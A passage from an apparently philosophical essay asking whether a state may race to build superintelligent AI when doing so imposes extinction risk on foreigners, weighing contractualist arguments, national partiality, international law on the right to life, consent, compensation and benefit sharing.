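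He treats customary law as a rough guide to people's settled moral convictions, but it may be less reliable than he allows. States developed these rules partly to protect their own sovereignty, so the ban on cross-border fumes may reflect respect for foreign governments more than concern for foreigners' health. Even so, his examples make it hard to assume that a state which may benefit its citizens more than foreigners may also harm foreigners more than its citizens.

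### How much extra weight the race would need

Suppose the state multiplies each citizen's complaint by a fixed number anyway. The table shows how large that number must be for the race to go ahead in the running case. For limited aggregation, the table assumes that a complaint is relevant if it is at least a twentieth as strong as the one it competes with.

| Added risk to each foreigner | Comparing one by one | Limited aggregation | Full aggregation |
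|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | No extra weight | 1.4 | 1.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 140 | 165 |
| 1 in 100 | 700 | 14,000 | 16,500 |

If a state gives its citizens' objections 7 times the weight of foreigners', a citizen's loss of just under six years of life counts as much as a foreigner's loss of 40. At 700 times the weight, a citizen's loss of about three weeks counts as much, and at 16,500 times, a loss of less than a day does.

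Limited aggregation requires slightly less weight on citizens' complaints than full aggregation does, because a large weight makes each foreigner's complaint too weak, compared with a citizen's, to be relevant. The number of foreigners then no longer matters. This seems like a trick, and a contractualist can prevent it by deciding which complaints are relevant before applying the weight. Justifying the race would then require a weight of 1.65 at the lowest level of risk and 165 at the middle one. At a risk of 1 in 100, no weight would be enough, because a citizen's 5 hours would be irrelevant beside a foreigner's 146 days.

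Modest favouritism towards citizens could therefore decide the matter at a risk of 1 in a million if complaints may be added together. If they may not, it could still decide the matter at a risk of 1 in 100, provided that one citizen has a great deal to gain. For example, if the patient who cannot wait for a cure is a citizen, giving her 73 days a weight of slightly more than 2 makes them outweigh the farmer's 146.

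Defenders of national partiality say where it applies but rarely how much extra weight it allows. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, holds that a government may give extra weight to its members' interests when it provides resources or protects people from third parties. He contrasts these positive duties with the duty not to violate people's rights oneself. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues more generally that some relationships, including the one between fellow nationals, justify partiality only in certain contexts or for certain goods. The paper uses this claim to defend national partiality against an objection based on war.

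Parents may favor their own children only in some ways. A mother may pay for her child's piano lessons even if the money could have bought medicine for someone else's child, but she may not speed through a playground to get her child to the lesson on time. Similarly, some people would defend a government that sent its only rescue ship to one citizen and left seven foreigners to drown, but few would defend one that sank the foreigners' boat to save the citizen.

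The race is more like the speeding than the piano lessons, because the state would be helping to create the danger. So a defender of partiality who agrees with Miller should probably give citizens no extra weight here, or a weight of 1. Someone who takes Goodin's legal examples at face value might give them a weight below 1. If an hour taken from a foreigner counted as much as two hours denied to a citizen, the break-even risk would fall to about 1 in 140,000.

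### A government entrusted with its citizens' safety

Citizens have entrusted their government with their safety, and they could lose their freedom if a hostile rival won the race. This is a better defence of giving their objections more weight than the claim that they matter more than foreigners. A minister who gave up their security out of concern for foreigners would seem to betray the people she serves.

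Nagel argues in *Ruthlessness in Public Life* that people who take public office acquire an obligation to serve a particular group, which limits how far they may act on other considerations, such as the good of mankind. He allows that they should perhaps use the power of the office mainly for that group's benefit, but denies that this relaxes the prohibitions on harming others. Signing a contract with the Mafia can't oblige anyone to kill indebted gamblers, and parents can't commit themselves to serving their children in complete disregard of everyone else. States may favour their own populations, he writes, "though not at any cost whatever to the rest of the world".

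A minister could reply that Nagel also lets governments do things that private individuals may not. If robbers attack two people, one of them may not force the other to fight, yet a state may conscript both. Nagel reasons that public institutions exist to achieve good results on a large scale and must treat the people under them impartially, within limits that courts enforce. But the legislature's authority also depends partly on answering to voters, and the farmer has no vote. A greater concern for results also does little to justify this race, which would cause 800,000 foreign deaths on average at an added risk of 1 in 10,000.

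The trust also doesn't explain why citizens' complaints should outweigh equally strong ones from abroad. Malawi's government is a trustee too, and the farmer is in its care. If every government could give extra weight to its own people's complaints, the verdict would depend on which government happened to be deciding.

The threat of a hostile rival changes the comparison because it changes what each citizen stands to lose. Suppose life under the rival would be worth half as much to a citizen as life in a free country. For someone with 40 years left, losing the race would be as bad as losing 20 years of life. Each percentage point by which racing reduces the chance of losing is then worth 73 days to each citizen. But racing also exposes citizens to the catastrophe. A 1 in 100 risk of it is an expected loss of 146 days for each of them, the same as for the farmer.

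At a risk of 1 in 100, racing is bad for the citizens themselves if it lowers the chance of foreign domination by less than 2 percentage points, so a conscientious trustee would refuse to race. Between 2 and 4 points, the citizens gain on balance, but the farmer's complaint is stronger than any of theirs. Above 4 points, a citizen's complaint is stronger even without extra weight. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the thresholds fall to 0.02 and 0.04 points. Adding everyone's complaints together raises the threshold for justifying the race to about 49 points at a risk of 1 in 100, and to about half a point at 1 in 10,000.

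These thresholds halve for a government that considers domination as bad as death, and they rise for anyone who agrees with Compton that even Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. But on most views, a sincere and well-founded fear of a hostile rival does more to justify the state in imposing the risk than any plausible degree of favouritism towards its own citizens.

The threat of foreign control strengthens citizens' complaint against restraint only if restraint would let the rival win. Under an agreement that both sides kept, citizens would not fall under foreign control, and their complaint would shrink to something like the 5 hours of forgone benefits. The farmer also has a freedom to lose. A lead large enough to subjugate a rival superpower would be large enough to subjugate Malawi, and her objection to being subjugated counts as much as a citizen's. If one of the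 two powers is bound to dominate her, it may make little difference to her which one does. Compared with joint restraint, though, the race exposes her to domination as well as death, so her complaint is stronger than the 146 days alone would make it.

A government facing imminent conquest might still claim an emergency exception for the race. Goodin notes that a government may normally requisition ships registered in its own country but not foreign ones, even in its own waters, and that the law makes an exception for extreme emergencies. But a legal power to take foreigners' ships in an emergency does not show that a state may risk foreigners' lives.

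### The right to life

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk that AI will cause human extinction. The right to life forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from threats that others create. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee described this as a duty to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, even ones that never cause a death. The Committee has considered threats from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.

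Druzin and colleagues combine these rulings with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious or irreversible harm. They infer that states must act on the danger from AI even though experts disagree about its size.

Druzin and colleagues also think the duty extends to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights stated in a 2017 advisory opinion that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the damage comes from activities within its territory or under its control. The court was discussing environmental harm, but they see no reason to treat other threats to life differently. If they are right, the farmer's right to life gives the racing state duties towards her, even though she has never been there.

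The argument depends on extending rulings about pollution, floods and climate change to AI, which is a different kind of danger. In an earlier case about protecting people from crime, the European Court required a "real and immediate risk" to particular individuals, which would be hard to show for AI. The Human Rights Committee has explicitly endorsed precaution only for environmental threats. Other scholars object to the conclusion itself. John McGinnis, for example, argues that regulating AI for existential risks now would sacrifice substantial and certain benefits to guard against dangers on which there is no consensus.

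It also goes too far, as a moral argument, to say, as Druzin and colleagues do, that no legitimate aim, including national defence, could justify developing AI if the result were human extinction. Surely no such aim could justify extinction itself, but a government that races imposes a *risk* of extinction, and Curran's flight path example shows why a rule cannot ignore the size of a risk.

The duty they describe is less demanding than a ban. States must assess the risks, license and supervise the dangerous activity, and punish those responsible if it kills people, but they have some choice of means. A state with strict enough supervision could perhaps meet this duty and still race. It might also have to share what it knew about the risks. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear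 plant and to work out together how to deal with them. On the same reasoning, Malawi could ask to see the racing state's safety assessments. The state could not refuse by saying that private companies were doing the racing, because its duty to protect life includes supervising them.

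## Consent, compensation and a share of the benefits

Even a government that gave the farmer's life full weight would be deciding for her, and she might object that nobody had asked her. Häggström makes this complaint against AI companies, using the example of a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap as a canal bridge begins to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, whereas Sam Altman has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the other eight billion people whose lives his company may be risking. A government in an AI race can say that its voters chose it, but the farmer, as a foreigner, was not one of them.

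### Asking eight billion people

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient may refuse a treatment for any reason or none. Häggström doubts that the idea can be extended to projects that affect the whole world, and cites a dilemma raised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If each person affected may veto a project, no large project will go ahead. If they have no veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

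Unanimous consent would be almost impossible to get even if each person were extremely likely to agree. If each of 8 billion foreigners independently had only a 1 in a billion chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 1 in 3,000. Restraint would fail the same test, because a patient who cannot wait for a cure would veto it. If both racing and restraint need unanimous consent, the outcome depends on which one people treat as the default.

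MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, accepts that nobody can obtain actual consent to decisions affecting large numbers of people, and looks instead to what a reasonable person would agree to. Scanlon's test is similar, and it can give a different answer from actual consent. Someone may refuse a trivial risk out of spite, though he could not reasonably reject a principle permitting it. Someone may also agree to a grave risk because a government has told her it is negligible, or because she badly needs the money on offer, even though she has good reason to reject it.

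Häggström's remedy is collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. That would be an improvement for citizens of the racing state, but it would do nothing for the farmer unless she could vote too. She could vote in a worldwide referendum, but the majority could then choose to endanger her for its own benefit, which contractualism is largely meant to rule out. A referendum on a finished plan would also come rather late. Her complaint depends on which alternatives were available, so she has reason to want a say while governments are still working them out.

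### What people abroad think

Many foreigners like AI more than the farmer's objection might suggest. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries, and in 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives (Chalfant 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The optimism is widespread outside the West, and these are only the first results from a survey planned for 140 countries (Gil 2026, *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI*).

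Western publics are warier. In September 2026 Politico published a poll of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, which Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* summarises in Russian. In each country, between 45% and 51% of people thought AI had gone far enough and should slow down, while 31% to 40% wanted more powerful models. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In an AP-NORC poll the following month, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), nearly two-thirds of Americans, whose country is the most likely to race, thought development was too fast.

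The answers depend a good deal on the question. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert (2026) describes another survey of 37 countries, in which the Pew Research Center found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. People can expect AI to be useful to them but bad for their country's workers. They may also know little about it. In an earlier Pew survey, Futurism reports, only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with roughly half of adults in Japan, Germany and France. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question clear in one country may confuse people in another.

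Polls are still relevant to a contractualist because reasonable rejection depends on the reasons that people in a given position generally have. If most people in poor countries expect to gain from AI, that is some evidence that the running case is wrong to assume they get nothing. The evidence is weak because most of these poll questions are about AI in general. Someone who likes using a chatbot for farming advice has not agreed that another country may risk her life to build superintelligence a few years sooner.

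On a more relevant question in the Politico poll, 44% of people who had voted for Donald Trump wanted AI slowed down, and 40% thought the United States must not fall behind other countries even if that meant additional risks. But these voters are citizens of the racing state, and most of the people who would bear the additional risks live elsewhere. Even if 90% of Malawians agreed with the 40%, they could not give up the farmer's complaint on her behalf. A frightened majority also could not make her complaint stronger than the risk warrants, except to the extent that living in fear is itself a burden.

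### Leaving nobody worse off

If the state can't get the farmer's consent, it might at least make sure the race doesn't leave her worse off. *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp 2015) proposes a similar rule, that regulators should permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. American regulators have generally had to maximise net benefits to society instead. Morgan-Knapp's example is fracking for gas near his home. He has too little land to sell drilling rights, so he would bear risks to his health and property while other people made the money.

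Morgan-Knapp's rule is much stricter than comparing complaints one by one, which permits the race at a risk of 1 in a million. Under his rule, any net loss to the farmer, even of one second, is enough to stop the race. This looks like the air travel problem again, since the Amish gain nothing from aeroplanes and may be killed by one. He answers that, besides banning an activity or permitting it as it stands, regulators can demand stricter safety standards and can require the people who benefit to pass some of the benefit on.

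Safety standards would have to be higher than cost-benefit analysis would justify. In the fracking case, a cheaper well casing saves money for the company and its customers, and an ordinary regulator weighs that saving against the risk of a leak. Morgan-Knapp's regulator ignores the saving when working out what the neighbours are owed, because the neighbours don't receive it. Similarly, a racing state could not weigh the value of finishing six months earlier against the farmer's risk. It would have to slow down, test more and release later for as long as that made her safer.

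However, safety alone can never satisfy the rule for someone who gets nothing from the activity. Morgan-Knapp admits this about the Amish, because no regulation can prevent every plane crash. Similarly, a state could hardly reduce the added risk from AI to zero and still race. So it must also give the farmer enough to make up for the remaining risk, beyond any benefits from AI that would reach her anyway. For the Amish, he suggests using air travel taxes to fund their medical care or schools, or reducing their other taxes.

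People often accept a risk of death in exchange for a benefit, for instance when they drive to a more distant shop to save money, though some will dislike the idea of paying people to make up for such a risk. Morgan-Knapp's rule lets a benefit to one person make up for a risk to the same person, which is no more objectionable to a contractualist than spending an hour at the dentist for the sake of healthier teeth. But the farmer, unlike the driver, doesn't get to choose whether to make the trade.

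### The size of the bill

Governments already put a price on small risks, using what economists call the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and the value is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was somewhat higher, at $13.7 million. At the round figure of $10 million, the race would cost:

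| Added risk | Payment to each foreigner | Total | Cost to each citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | $80 billion | $235 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion | $23,500 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $800 trillion | $2.4 million |

Using the department's figure would raise every amount by 37%, bringing the lowest total to about $110 billion. The last row is probably too low with either figure, because people tend to want more than a hundred times as much money to accept a hundred times the risk.

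A rich country could find $80 billion, but even at the lowest level of risk its citizens would pay more than they gained, because a citizen's 5 hours are worth only $143 if 40 years of life are worth $10 million. They would do better to choose restraint. The gains cover the payments only when the added risk is below about 1 in 1.65 million. Full aggregation sets the same limit, because the winners can pay all the losers in full only if the winners' total gain is larger than the losers' total loss. Here, though, the losers actually get the money, whereas a utilitarian would let the race proceed below that limit whether or not anyone paid the farmer.

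It is less clear that a strict contractualist can insist on these payments. At a risk of 1 in a million, racing without payment burdens each foreigner by the equivalent of $10. Restraint burdens each citizen by $143, and paying everyone costs each citizen $235. A strict contractualist compares these burdens one person at a time, and the foreigner's is the smallest, so she can't reasonably reject the race without payment. Morgan-Knapp expects payments not to be unduly burdensome, and he is surely right about the Amish, because there are few of them and many passengers to pay them. But in the running case, there are more than 23 people owed compensation for each person who could pay.

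The farmer does better if the state compensates her with health care. Suppose a clinic in her district could add a year to people's lives for every $100 it spent. Giving her back 21 minutes would then cost less than half a cent. If the state could do the same for every foreigner, each citizen would pay about 9 cents, which is worth roughly 12 seconds of life at the rate used above. A citizen can hardly refuse to give up 12 seconds to save someone else 21 minutes, so the farmer can reasonably reject a race that comes without the clinic. This holds even at a risk of 1 in a million, where she has no good objection to the race itself when complaints are compared one at a time. The same argument would not work for a Canadian, whose health is already good and expensive to improve.

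But if rich countries ought to fund such clinics anyway, as many philosophers believe, the state cannot count them as payment for the risk. A man who owes his neighbour $100 doesn't earn the right to drive over her lawn by repaying it. The farmer should compare the race plus a clinic with restraint plus whatever aid she was already owed, so the state must offer her something beyond that aid.

### Cheaper lives

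The bill would also shrink if the state used lower values for poorer people. Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for safety or the extra wages they earn in dangerous jobs, and poor people have less to spend. If the farmer earns a hundredth of what an American earns, and the value falls in proportion, the state owes her 10 cents instead of the $10 it would owe an American for the same risk. If payments to all foreigners averaged $2, the total would be $16 billion, or $47 for each citizen, and the race would be worth having after all.

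The 10 cents may simply be the amount that makes a very poor person no worse off, since it buys her more of what she needs than it would buy an American. So the payment need not treat her life as worth a hundredth of an American's, as an obvious objection claims. But it would still be cheaper to endanger her because she is poor. Morgan-Knapp raises the same worry about dangerous industries. Compensating poor people costs less, so companies will tend to put the risks where poor people live, and many of those people are poor because of past injustice.

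He replies that the people affected would still be no worse off, and often better off, and that governments should deal with past injustice through their policies as a whole. This seems right for a factory that could go in one of two towns, but it is less convincing for the race, which puts everyone at risk at once. Two people who bear the same risk for the same project would receive $10 and 10 cents. The one who received less could ask why, since the loss that contractualists compare, 21 minutes of life, is the same for both. If the race is affordable only because most foreigners are poor, then it depends on people who already have the least accepting a worse bargain.

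A duty to pay would at least give the state a reason to be careful. Reducing the added risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would save it $7.9 trillion at the American rate. But it would save as much by merely claiming the reduction, so somebody outside the government would have to check the estimate, as with a shared cap on risk.

### Paying afterwards

Most people would expect a government to help the victims of its policy after the harm, as well as paying everyone a little beforehand. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why it should. In Endörfer's version of the Amish farmer's story, the debris takes off Jeb's arm instead of killing him. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a 1 in a million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay each injured person $500,000, which Endörfer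 assumes would fully make up for the harm, or they could pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing more.

Beforehand, each scheme is worth 50 cents to each person, since a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 has an expected value of 50 cents. So if only prospects count, nobody can reasonably reject the advance payment in favour of the other scheme. If the airlines offered $1 in advance, everyone would have reason to prefer that. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost an arm, that he has already had his dollar.

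Endörfer considers several replies. Fear of being left without help is a burden, but a slightly larger advance payment could cover it. Risk-averse people would rather have the insurance, but most would still prefer $10,000 for certain to a tiny chance of $500,000. An ex ante contractualist may also appeal to a general duty to help people in serious need, but Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty requires only a drive to the hospital, the ex ante view is still callous. If the duty is generous enough to fully compensate for the injury, ex post contractualists can appeal to it too. They could then permit air travel, because its victims would end up no worse off, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage of forbidding less.

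The generous version of the duty seems more defensible than Endörfer allows. Once Jeb is injured, refusing to help him is a new decision, and Frick already requires governments to justify each step of a policy when they take it. Jeb's loss is then certain, and helping him would cost each passenger almost nothing. This duty would indeed make the ex post view more permissive about injuries, but the two views would still disagree about deaths, which no payment can compensate for. Endörfer accepts that death cannot be compensated, and suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over homes if they will foreseeably kill someone.

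For a racing state, Endörfer's argument matters most in disasters that leave many people alive. If a badly tested system shut down Malawi's power grid, the racing government would still owe the farmer help, even if it had sent her $10 a few years earlier. But it might be unable to pay after a large disaster. At $10 million a life, 100 million deaths would come to $1,000 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Morgan-Knapp notes a similar problem with ordinary companies, which may go bankrupt or move their dangerous work into a subsidiary with no money. He suggests making them pay into a fund in advance, or buy bonds large enough to cover the worst case. The bonds would be repaid with interest if the worst did not happen.

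Neither device helps with extinction, because there would be nobody to claim the money. The bond would not deter the state either, since the state would get its money back if humanity survived and would no longer exist if humanity died out. Morgan-Knapp mentions in a footnote that when death would be almost instant and the victims gain nothing from the activity, benefits may have to reach them beforehand. So the state can lower the farmer's risk, pay her while she is alive, or give her a share in what AI produces. Paying in advance was callous in Jeb's case, but it is the only way compensation for extinction could reach her.

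### Sharing the gains and the decision

A share in AI's benefits could satisfy Morgan-Knapp's rule if it is large enough, reaches the farmer before a catastrophe would, and gives her something she wouldn't get under restraint. The share doesn't have to be certain. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the American rate, a promise of $2,000 with an even chance of being kept would be enough.

A promise to share the benefits might not be kept. A state that won a decisive advantage over every other country could break any promise it had made to Malawi, and a state that did not win might have little to share. Many people seem not to expect much generosity. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 51% of American adults thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% thought it would narrow it. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found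 that more foreigners trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. A government that meant to keep its promise could start paying other countries before it entered the race.

Recent proposals fall far short of this. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share its experience and products with developing countries. The same month, the United States announced a programme to export complete packages of AI technology to its allies. Cheap translation or diagnosis might well be worth more to the farmer than 21 minutes of life. But both countries could provide these with existing systems, without racing to superintelligence, so such benefits do little to compensate her for the risk the race would add. Customers of an export programme also have to pay, so they gain only what the technology is worth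 to them beyond its price. Sharing the most powerful systems could even increase the farmer's risk by giving more states the means to race.

Other proposals would give foreigners a say. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. Malawi can therefore publicly raise the farmer's objection with the racing state and draw on scientific advice that the racing state did not write. But neither can stop anyone from racing, and both cover only non-military uses of AI, while much of the case for racing is military.

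Hansson offers a more demanding standard for such arrangements. As Morgan-Knapp reports it, a person may be exposed to a risk only if the practice that creates it works to her advantage, and only if she has as much influence over her exposure as everyone similarly exposed could have without destroying the benefits. Morgan-Knapp finds parts of this too vague, and doubts that even the transport system as a whole benefits the Amish. The influence requirement is still useful here, because meeting it would take more than a hearing but less than a veto. A catastrophe would kill both the farmer and a voter in the racing state, but only the voter can help remove the government that took the risk. Malawi would need at least a vote in some body that could set limits on the race, and the racing states would have to accept those limits even when they lost the vote.
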